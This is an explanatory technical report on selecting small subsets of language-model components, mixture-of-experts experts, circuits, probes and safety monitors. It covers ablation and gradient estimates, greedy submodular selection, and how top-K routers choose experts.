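# Choosing a Small Subset of Model Components, Experts or Monitors to Run or Inspect

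## What is being chosen, and what counts as a good subset

A large language model has thousands of internal parts, and a company that deploys one can add dozens of systems to check what users ask and what the model answers. Running or studying all of them on every input takes too many resources. Subset selection is the task of choosing the few that are worth running or studying. Engineers do this to shrink a model so that it fits on fewer chips, researchers do it to find the parts behind a single behaviour, and safety teams do it to decide which checks to run on which conversations. These fields use different terms, but they all face the problem of picking k out of n candidates.

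### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. Each layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel, carrying information from one token to another. The second is a feed-forward block, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's numbers separately.

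*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts connect, and much later work has adopted its description. Each token has a running list of numbers, called its residual stream. A head or block reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, uses the product to compute a result, and adds that result to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original numbers and everything earlier heads and blocks have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

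A transformer adds its components' outputs together, so researchers can remove a head by leaving its term out of the sum, and everything after it still runs. This is called ablation. Researchers delete a component's contribution, or replace it with a neutral value such as its average, and look at what changes. Later components take the whole sum as input, so removing one term changes what they compute. The damage from removing two components together therefore may not equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

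In this report, a component is any separable part of a model, so the number of components depends on how finely the model is divided. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five small models with roughly two to four billion parameters (the learned numbers that define a model). Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components when they counted attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted the individual neurons inside those blocks. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes a component, which is a place where computation happens, from a feature, which is a hypothesis about a variable the model uses, often a direction in the residual stream. Unlike heads and neurons, which are part of the architecture, features have to be found.

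### Experts, circuits, probes and monitors

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel blocks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, scores the experts for each token and picks the top few. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models studied in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), has 48 such layers with 256 experts each, and runs eight experts in each layer per token. The experts account for 116 billion of its 122 billion parameters.

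A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hypothesise carries out one behaviour, such as adding two numbers. The model still runs in full after they propose a circuit.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a score, such as the likelihood that the user wants help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind at Google DeepMind. Their main advantage is that they add little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. Probes began as a research tool, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that companies now also run them in production to catch misuse.

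A probe in that role is one kind of monitor, a term for any system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or activations for a problem, including a second language model that acts as judge. A judge about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of serving each request, according to Kramár and colleagues, so operators look for ways to use such judges sparingly. They may use a panel, which combines the verdicts of a few judges on the same item, or a cascade, in which a less expensive monitor scores every item and its scores determine which items a more expensive one examines.

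### The problem in general form

Write N for the set of n candidates and S for the subset under consideration. Let V(S) be the value of having exactly that subset. The task is then to

choose S from N so that V(S) is as large as possible, subject to |S| = k,

where |S| is the number of members of S and k is the budget. If the candidates differ in price, a limit on total cost replaces the limit on their number.

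In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) study language models that answer true-or-false questions. From a pool of m models, with k calls allowed per question, they want the set whose combined answer has the lowest probability of error, assuming the best possible rule for combining answers. Tseng and colleagues look for a fixed number of experts to delete so that the layer's output changes as little as possible, which is equivalent to choosing which experts to keep. *Optimal Expert Selection for Distributed Mixture-of-Experts at the Wireless Edge* (2025) instead minimizes the energy the chosen experts use, while requiring them to reach a minimum total score.

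All of these formulations require someone to decide what V measures and then estimate it on calibration data, a sample of inputs that stands in for those the system will receive later. Much of the disagreement between selection methods comes from how they define and estimate V.

### Running or inspecting, once or every time

V should measure different things depending on whether the subset will be run or inspected. When engineers run a subset to save memory or computation, the other candidates stop contributing, so V should measure how well the remaining model performs. Researchers who inspect a subset usually leave the whole model in place, so V should measure how much the subset reveals about it. A poor choice of experts to run makes the model worse, which ordinary testing may expose, whereas a poor choice of what to inspect misinforms the people overseeing the model without changing the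 model itself.

Timing matters as well. An engineer can make one choice and keep it for good, or a mechanism can choose afresh for each input.

| | One fixed choice | A new choice for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Run a subset | Delete half the experts in every layer; drop whole layers | A router picks eight experts per token; the model skips layers on some inputs |
| Inspect a subset | Identify the circuit behind a behaviour; settle which layer a probe reads; appoint a panel of judges | A cascade passes only the doubtful conversations to a costly monitor |

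Choosing one fixed subset for all inputs can free memory, which choosing a new subset for each input generally can't do. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B runs about 3% of its experts on any one token, but all 256 per layer have to stay in memory because any of them may be used for the next token. The experts take up about 240 GB, and Tseng and colleagues calculate that deleting half of them would shrink the model to 125 GB. Spending hours of computation on a fixed choice is also soon worthwhile because it is done only once, whereas a per-input choice has to be quick enough to make for every input. However, choosing per input allows the model to use different experts for a chemistry question and a legal question.

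The categories in the table can overlap. For example, after an engineer deletes half the experts, the router still picks eight of the remaining ones for each token. Monitors belong in more than one row because an operator runs a monitor to inspect the model, and both running and inspecting use resources.

### Why nobody tries every subset

Exhaustive search works when there are few candidates. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open mixture-of-experts model, has eight experts per layer, so there are only 70 ways to keep four in a layer. *STUN* (2024) and *Mosaic Pruning* (2025), two studies of how to delete experts, both treat exhaustive search as feasible at that size. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways to keep 30 of 60 experts, and for a model with 60 per layer *Mosaic Pruning* removes experts one at a time instead.

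There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to choose k components from n. For eight experts out of 256, that is about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ sets. A machine that tested a million sets per second would need about 13 years to test them all, for one layer and one token. Keeping 128 of 256 allows about 6 × 10⁷⁵ sets. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, cite a figure of that order to explain why they left exhaustive search out of their comparison on DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer. They estimated that a greedy search, which decides on one expert at a time, would take about 25,000 evaluations per layer, and considered even that too many. Exhaustive search is also impractical for circuits, since even in the smallest model that Li and Subramani used, there are roughly 4 × 10³¹ ways to pick 23 of the 234 heads and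 blocks.

If V(S) is the sum of a separate score for each member, scoring all 256 candidates and sorting them finds the best subset, however many subsets are possible. A router picks its experts this way. The problem becomes hard when the value of one candidate depends on which others are present, as it does for components that feed one another or judges that make the same mistakes. *Optimal Expert Selection for Distributed Mixture-of-Experts at the Wireless Edge* shows that it can also be hard when experts differ in the resources they use. That version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of experts, so practical methods approximate the best subset.

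### What "good" can mean

The most direct measure is retained accuracy, or retention, which is the reduced model's score on a test divided by the full model's score. Calculating it requires test questions with known answers, and the result holds only for that test. Dong and colleagues kept half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, chosen using 25 problems from a mathematics competition. On the next year's competition, the reduced model scored 79.17 against the full model's 77.08, a retention of 103%. On AgentBench-OS, where a model operates a computer through typed commands, the reduced model scored 3.47 against 40.51, a retention of 9%.

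Output reconstruction avoids the need for right answers. One runs the model, or a single layer of it, with and without the deleted parts on the same inputs and measures the distance between the two outputs. *STUN* writes this for a deleted set S as

E(S) = ‖M(x; θ) − M(x; θ − θ_S)‖,

where M(x; θ) is the output on inputs x with all parameters θ in place, θ_S are the parameters of the deleted experts, and the bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. A small distance is reassuring but settles less than one would like. *Mosaic Pruning* reports that sets chosen this way on general text tend to keep generalist experts and lose the specialists that professional tasks need.

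Choosing a subset for accuracy can give a very different result from choosing it for reconstruction, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by adding up the contributions of three components, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Component A contributes +4, B contributes −3 and C contributes −2. The total is −1, so the full model answers "no", which is correct. The budget allows two components.

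| Pair kept | Total | Distance from the full total of −1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | 2 | Yes (wrong) |
| A and C | +2 | 3 | Yes (wrong) |
| B and C | −5 | 4 | No (correct) |

Selecting by reconstruction favours A and B, the pair closest to the full total, but this pair gets the question wrong. Selecting by accuracy favours B and C, which gets the question right despite being furthest from the total. However, B and C can fail on other questions. If A contributes +6 on a second question and the others are unchanged, the full model correctly answers "yes", as do A and B, but B and C still produce "no". This failure would go unnoticed if the first question were the only calibration data.

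The usual measure for a circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is removed. This too depends on what is compared. On the first question, B and C are perfectly faithful if we compare answers, but they are the least faithful pair if we compare totals. Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the missing components, which may be zero, an average, or a value taken from another input. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which switching between these replacements reversed the ranking of circuit-finding methods. A circuit can also be very important for a task without being specific to it. With one of their two scoring methods, Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own heads and blocks lowered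 accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating those found for other tasks.

Monitors should be judged by both the share of problems they detect and their rate of false alarms, because a monitor that flags every conversation detects every problem. Kramár and colleagues combine the two error rates into one weighted figure, with the most weight on false alarms over harmless traffic. This weighting makes sense because attackers' requests look much like the ordinary work of people who defend computer systems. The number of judges on a panel is a poor guide to how much the panel will detect, since judges share errors. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones.

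Resource use can be a limit on the choice or one more thing to minimise. The resources include memory, computation, time, and money per query. Saving one may not save another. For example, experts that the router leaves idle need no computation but still take up memory. A cheaper arrangement does not always perform worse. Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, and used Flash only when the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low. The pair made fewer weighted errors on their test data than Flash did alone, at about one-fiftieth of the computing cost, although the error bars are wide.

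## Scoring candidates one at a time, and choosing them as a set

The simplest way to choose k components is to score each one independently of the others and keep the k with the highest scores. Joint selection compares whole subsets instead. Individual scoring needs far fewer measurements, but it is only guaranteed to find the best subset when a subset's value is the sum of its members' values.

### The ablation effect and its gradient estimate

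Researchers usually score an individual component by its ablation effect, the change in the model's behaviour when they replace that component's activation. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) take the replacement from a second prompt with a different answer, a form of ablation called activation patching. In one of their pairs, the first prompt gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and the second gives the city as Beijing.

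Write a for the component's activation on the first prompt, a′ for its activation on the second, and L for the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct next token. The ablation effect is

I = L(a′) − L(a),

where L(a′) is the loss on the first prompt after the swap, with all later components free to respond. The score is the size of I, averaged over pairs of prompts.

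Each component needs its own run. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, because every neuron counts once per token. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves slightly:

Î = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a.

An activation is usually a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Two ordinary runs give a and a′ for every component. One backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients during training) gives all the gradients, so the method needs three passes in total instead of billions.

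The estimate assumes the loss follows a straight line from a to a′. Attention heads often break this assumption. A head calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for each earlier token, and if only one token's input to that calculation changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. At an input of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025. Cutting the input to 0 lowers the weight by about 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015.

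Errors also arise when a component affects the output by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose it adds 1.00 directly and subtracts 0.90 through a later component, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second route by 10%, the estimated effect is 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues found both problems in the Pythia family of open models. They fix the first by recalculating the attention weights exactly. For the second, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They also recommend using the estimates only as a filter, then measuring the true effects of the components that rank highest. This catches overestimates, but it misses components that the filter drops because their effects were underestimated. To bound what the filter misses, they patch random groups of the remaining components.

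The errors can be large. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with true effects on fourteen model-task pairs. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. They then added the next term of the approximation, ½(a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a), where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes with the activation. They computed this term either once or in five smaller steps.

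| Model and task | Gradient estimate | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | Not reported |
| GPT-2, working out which name comes next | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, working out which name comes next | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction nearly removes the error in some cases but barely helps with factual recall. A single step made Pythia-410M's estimates much worse. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change. Correcting only for the curve of a neuron's own activation function produced errors above 750%.

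This kind of error can change which components are selected. In the GPT-2 task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". One attention head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, so a researcher who used the estimate to pick the top 20 heads would leave it out. The correction moves it up to 12th.

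### Duplicates and complements

Even an exact ablation effect is a score for one component on its own. Suppose a function depends on two parts, A and B, and let V be 1 when the function works fully and 0 when it fails.

| | V with neither | V with A only | V with B only | V with both | Loss from removing A | Gain from adding A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
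| Complements | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent halves | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

If A and B are duplicates, each has an ablation effect of zero because the other does the same job. An engineer who deletes every component with a score of zero will delete both and destroy the function. If A and B are complements, ablation shows that both matter, but someone building a subset from nothing will see no gain from adding either one alone and may stop there. Removing a component and adding it give the same score only when A and B are independent halves.

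Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe duplicates as OR circuits and complements as AND circuits. They advise researchers to choose the direction of the experiment accordingly, because breaking one part of a working run reveals complements, while restoring one part of a broken run reveals duplicates.

Gradients also miss duplicates. A simple network can compute OR as 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), where x and y are each 0 or 1. When both are 1, a slight change to either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate like this. None of the three circuit-finding methods they tried identified both heads.

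*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of the same patterns in a trained model. The researchers sorted connections in GPT-2 small into AND, OR and additive groups, then removed either one or two connections leading into the same component. In AND groups, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. In OR groups, removing one did little. In additive groups, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The test is weaker than it may seem because they had sorted the connections by how the model responded to breaking and restoring them, which is closely related to what the test measures.

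A search that removes one connection at a time tends to keep only one of two duplicates. Removing the first has no effect, so the search discards it, and the second then becomes essential. Which one survives depends on the order of testing. This suits an engineer who wants the smallest subset that still works, but a researcher who wants to know everything in the model that can produce the behaviour needs both. To find them, Chen and colleagues run the experiment in both directions and combine the results.

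### Compensation in larger models

Exact duplicates are an idealisation, but language models often partly compensate for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%, so an ablation would show only about 30% of the layer's normal contribution.

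Researchers can't correct for this by scaling up every score by the same factor, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) show in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They ablated individual attention heads and compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the fall in that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3. The amount made up varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the model did better without the head. A ranking by ablation effect therefore understates some heads much more than others.

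There are two accounts of what is happening, and they have different implications for selection. On one account, a backup component starts working when the main one fails, which makes the two something like duplicates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating component was pushing against the main one all along, and that ablation merely relieves the pressure. They tested this by varying the strength of the signal in one or two neurons that carry a model's verdict on whether a statement is true. Writing λ for that strength, with 1 as normal and 0 as no signal, they model a later component's contribution to the verdict as

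E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is a fixed slope. A backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal fell below some level. They found roughly straight lines instead. Of the 81 later neurons and similar units they examined across four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, which makes the units what they call counterweights.

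Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the correct answer's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 3. Ablating the neuron also removes the counterweight's response, so the score falls by only 2, even though the counterweight could not replace the neuron. A small ablation effect could therefore mean that a component has a substitute or that another component opposes it, and the component is safe to delete only in the first case. The evidence for counterweights is narrow so far. Ahmad and colleagues picked units already linked to words for true and false, and their main experiments use a single task, though seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task fit the same pattern.

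### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

Joint selection starts from the marginal gain, which is the value a candidate adds to a particular set:

V(i | S) = V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S).

A value function has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if a candidate never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it, that is, if V(i | S) ≥ V(i | T) whenever S is contained in T and i is in neither. Duplicates fit this definition, since B adds 1 to an empty set and 0 once A is present. Complements violate it because the value B adds rises from 0 to 1 when A is present. A function is monotone if adding a candidate never lowers the value.

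The greedy algorithm uses marginal gains in place of fixed scores:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Calculate the marginal gain of every remaining candidate.
3. Add the candidate with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has k members.

Suppose three monitors detect different kinds of attack, numbered 1 to 6, and an operator can run only two of the monitors. V is the number of kinds of attack that at least one chosen monitor detects.

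| Monitor | Attacks it detects | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | Already chosen |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 |

Greedy selection takes A first and then either of the others, for a total of 5. The best pair is B and C, which covers all 6. Greedy selection misses this pair because it picks A before checking how much B and C cover together.

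Greedy selection can't do much worse than this, however. In *An Analysis of Approximations for Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (1978), Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that if V is monotone and submodular and the empty set has value zero, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, or about 63%. Let V* be the value of the best set of size k. Adding all k members of that set to the current one would bring the value to at least V*. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least the remaining gap, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it. Greedy selection picks a candidate at least as good, so after k rounds the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V*, and that fraction is always below 1/e. With k = 2, the fraction is one quarter, so greedy selection must reach at least 75% of the best value. In the example it reaches 83%.

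The procedure takes roughly n × k evaluations of V, since every round tests all the remaining candidates. Picking 128 of 256 experts takes 256 + 255 + … + 129 = 24,640 evaluations, hence the figure of about 25,000 for DeepSeek-R1.

### Placing sensors whose readings overlap

The classic example of choosing among correlated signals is sensor placement. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, consider where to put a few sensors, such as thermometers in a building, so that their readings give as much information as possible about the places without one. An older approach puts each new sensor where the temperature is most uncertain given the readings so far. This tends to push sensors to the edges of the area, where they partly measure conditions outside it.

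Krause and colleagues instead maximise the mutual information between the chosen locations and all the others:

V(S) = H(X_rest) − H(X_rest | X_S).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and X_rest stands for the temperatures at the locations without sensors. V(S) is therefore the uncertainty about those locations that the sensors remove. If the temperatures follow a joint normal distribution, the marginal gain of location i is

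V(i | S) = ½ ln [ var(i | S) / var(i | the other unchosen locations) ].

The numerator is large when the existing sensors predict location i poorly, so a sensor there would add information that they don't provide. The denominator is small when the other unchosen locations predict location i well, so a sensor there would help predict those locations.

This example has five locations, four rooms and a garden shed. The temperatures in rooms A and B have a correlation of 0.9, those in rooms C and D have a correlation of 0.8, and the two pairs are independent of each other. Each room's temperature has a variance of 1. The shed's temperature has a variance of 1.5 and is unrelated to that of any room.

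| Location | Gain as the first sensor | Gain after choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | Already chosen |
| B | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Shed | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by individual score picks A and B, which together give no information about the other three locations. Greedy selection picks A and then C or D, for a total of 1.34. The older approach would start with the shed because it varies most.

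The table also shows two limits of this criterion. First, adding B lowers the value, so the function is not monotone. Krause and colleagues show that it is close enough to monotone when there are few sensors relative to possible locations, and the 63% guarantee then holds to within a small error. Second, the shed scores zero however much its owner cares about the temperature there. An operator choosing monitors would face the same problem if only one signal detected a rare kind of attack.

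For a panel of language models, the aim is to learn the correct answer rather than to predict the outputs of the models left out. Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the k most accurate models is optimal if their errors are independent. For dependent errors, they use greedy selection by mutual information with the correct answer. This mutual information doesn't always have diminishing returns. For example, two judges might each appear to answer at random but agree exactly when a statement is true. Either judge's answer alone provides no information, but adding the other's always reveals whether the statement is true.

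### Problems outside the guarantee, and other methods

Many selection problems in neural networks break one or both of the conditions for the 63% guarantee. When heads pass information to one another, adding one can make another more valuable, so returns increase. A counterweight lowers the model's score for the correct answer, so adding it to a subset can reduce the value. Experts can break both conditions when engineers measure value by how closely the chosen experts reproduce the layer's full output. If two experts contribute +3 and −3 to that output, the total is 0. Keeping neither reproduces it exactly, keeping one creates an error of 3, and adding the other removes the error. Combining verdicts by majority vote can also make a larger set worse. A judge who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a vote with two independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, because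 the majority is right only 79% of the time.

Greedy selection may still work well on such problems, but nothing guarantees it. One alternative is to add a term for each pair of candidates:

V(S) ≈ sum of aᵢ over members + sum of bᵢⱼ over pairs of members,

where aᵢ is the value of candidate i alone and bᵢⱼ is the value of the pair minus the values of its two members, taking an empty set as worth zero. For the duplicates above, b is −1, and for the complements it is +1, so the formula handles both correctly. There are 32,640 pairs among 256 experts, which is manageable if each term is cheap to estimate. HOPE, the method that Tseng and colleagues use to delete experts, likewise goes beyond individual scores. Pairwise terms can still fail for larger groups. Three identical copies have a true value of 1, but the formula gives 3 − 3 = 0. Finding the best subset under a pairwise formula is also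 a hard problem in its own right.

Continuous relaxation replaces each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts all the numbers together by following the gradient, and the k candidates with the highest numbers are kept. Each number's gradient changes as the others move, so a redundant candidate's number can fall during the search. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) applies this to experts with a method called OptEP. It also shows that taking the gradient only once, at a fixed starting point, gives an ordinary individual score. However, rounding the best numbers may not give the best subset.

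Integer programming keeps the yes-or-no choices and uses a solver to search for the best subset. The solver calculates a limit on how good the subsets in a group could be, and discards the group if none of them could beat the best subset found so far. If the solver finishes, it proves that its answer is optimal. The value function has to take a form the solver can handle, usually a sum of simple terms, so the proof applies to that formula and not necessarily to the model. Researchers have used integer programming to find circuits.

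Exhaustive search avoids these approximations but works only for small pools, where it is also useful for checking the other methods. On Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues compared OptEP with an exhaustive search for the lowest reconstruction error. The accuracy of the resulting models differed by at most 3 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the same check is infeasible on a layer with 128 experts.

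## How a router picks experts for each token

A router chooses experts by individual score, because comparing whole sets for every token would take far longer than running the experts.

### Top-K routing step by step

Engineers call this method top-K routing, where K is the budget. For a token with activation x, the layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, which produces one score per expert.
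2. It keeps the K experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns their scores into weights that add up to 1. For an expert with score sᵢ, the weight is gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the K selected experts.
4. The selected experts process x, and the others do nothing.
5. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

Suppose four experts, A, B, C and D, each output a single number. Their router scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1, and K is 2, so the router keeps A and B. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. If a slightly different activation raises C's score by 0.2 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the router keeps A and C instead.

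| Expert | Output | First score | First weight | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| B | 4 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | −4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| D | 2 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The layer's output jumps from 1.81 to −0.45. The output stays the same until C's score passes 1.0, when C replaces B entirely. If all four experts ran, the same increase in C's score would only raise its weight from 0.19 to 0.22.

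Some models vary this procedure. DeepSeek's models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. Top-p routing replaces the fixed K with a threshold. It calculates weights over all the experts, then selects experts from the highest weight down until their combined weight reaches the threshold. In the first case above, A has 0.57 of the total weight and B has 0.21, so a threshold of 0.5 selects only A, and a threshold of 0.7 selects both.

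*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings of four open models from 2024 and 2025. The table below adds the older Mixtral and the newer Qwen3.5. Its last column gives the natural logarithm of the number of possible sets of experts, which affects how hard routing is to learn.

| Model | Experts per layer | Picked per token | Possible sets | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
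| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 28 | 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 35,960 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, plus 2 shared | 6 | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 18.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 256 | 8 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 33.6 |

### Why unused experts get no learning signal

Nobody labels tokens with the experts that suit them. The router learns along with the rest of the model, by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss on the next token. Write L for the loss, h for the layer's output and Eᵢ(x) for the output of expert i. For a selected expert, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is

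∂L/∂sᵢ = gᵢ × [∂L/∂h · (Eᵢ(x) − h)].

It is zero for every other expert. Training therefore raises a selected expert's score if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would reduce the loss.

In the first case above, the output was 1.81. Suppose a lower output would have been better, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output. The gradient for B's score is 0.27 × (4 − 1.81) = 0.59, so training lowers that score. The gradient for A's score is −0.59, so training raises it. C's output of −4 would have reduced the loss most, but the gradient for C's score is zero because C did not run. If B's score keeps falling, C will eventually replace B, but C's output will have played no part in the change because the calculation doesn't use it.

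An expert that does not run also gets no signal for improving its weights. The experts that a router happens to favour early therefore get more training, which makes them better choices later. If nothing corrects this, routing can collapse, so that a few experts process nearly all the tokens. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier findings that routing settles early in training and changes little afterwards.

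Engineers counter collapse with load balancing, usually by adding a penalty to the loss. A widely used version is

R = λ × n × (sum of fᵢ × pᵢ over all n experts),

where fᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i across a batch of tokens, pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it before selection, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and perfectly even use, every fᵢ and pᵢ is ¼ and the penalty is λ. If two experts share all the work equally, it is 4 × (¼ + ¼) × λ, or 2λ. The gradient of the penalty pushes down the scores of heavily used experts, so others run more often and get some training.

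The load-balancing penalty can make the match between token and expert worse. If most of a batch is about chemistry and one expert handles chemistry best, the penalty lowers that expert's score on the tokens that suit it. The penalty depends only on how busy the experts are, not on how well they perform. The same is true of a newer method used in DeepSeek-V3, which replaces the penalty with a bonus added to each expert's score and adjusted according to its recent load. Yoon and colleagues do not measure how much balancing reduces accuracy, but they point out that none of the common versions gives the router information about which other set of experts would have done better on a particular token.

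### Swapping the experts a router picks

In *Mixture of Cache-Conditional Experts for Efficient Mobile Device Inference*, Skliar, van Rozendaal and colleagues (2024) tested routers by overriding their choices. They replaced the expert at a given rank with a random one and measured how well four models predicted Wikipedia text. Replacing the top-ranked expert made predictions severely worse. Replacing the second made them noticeably worse, but the models still worked. In the two models with many small experts, replacing the third or any lower-ranked expert made little difference.

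They also searched for the best pair of experts in Mixtral. The router picked that pair only 28% of the time on average, and 38% of the time in the last layer. A random guess among the 28 possible pairs would be right about 4% of the time. Missing the best pair may not matter much, because the swapping experiment suggests that several pairs are often almost equally good.

Skliar and colleagues used this slack to run models on phones, which can't hold every expert in fast memory. They add a bonus to the scores of experts that are already loaded, so a loaded expert can displace one that narrowly outscored it. The weights in step 3 still come from the original scores. The bonus more than halved the number of times the phone fetched an expert from slow storage. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 0.1% to 3%, and accuracy on test questions barely changed.

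### Which tokens go to the wrong experts

Averages like these could hide errors on a few important tokens, so Yoon and colleagues looked for such errors. They used the model's own solutions to mathematics problems, taking only solutions that had reached the right answer. At each token, they added random noise to the router's scores to draw 32 alternative sets from the 32 highest-scoring experts. Each alternative had the same number of experts as the router's own set. They ran the model with each set and recorded the probability it gave to the solution's next token.

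They then grouped tokens by the average probability over the alternatives. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

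On most tokens the choice of experts hardly matters, because any reasonable set predicts the next token. On fragile tokens, where the choice does matter, the best set in the last layer gave the right token a probability 20 percentage points higher than the router's set did. The gap was 11 points in the first layer and 13 in the middle one. In the last layers of the three other models tested, it ranged from 12 to 25 points.

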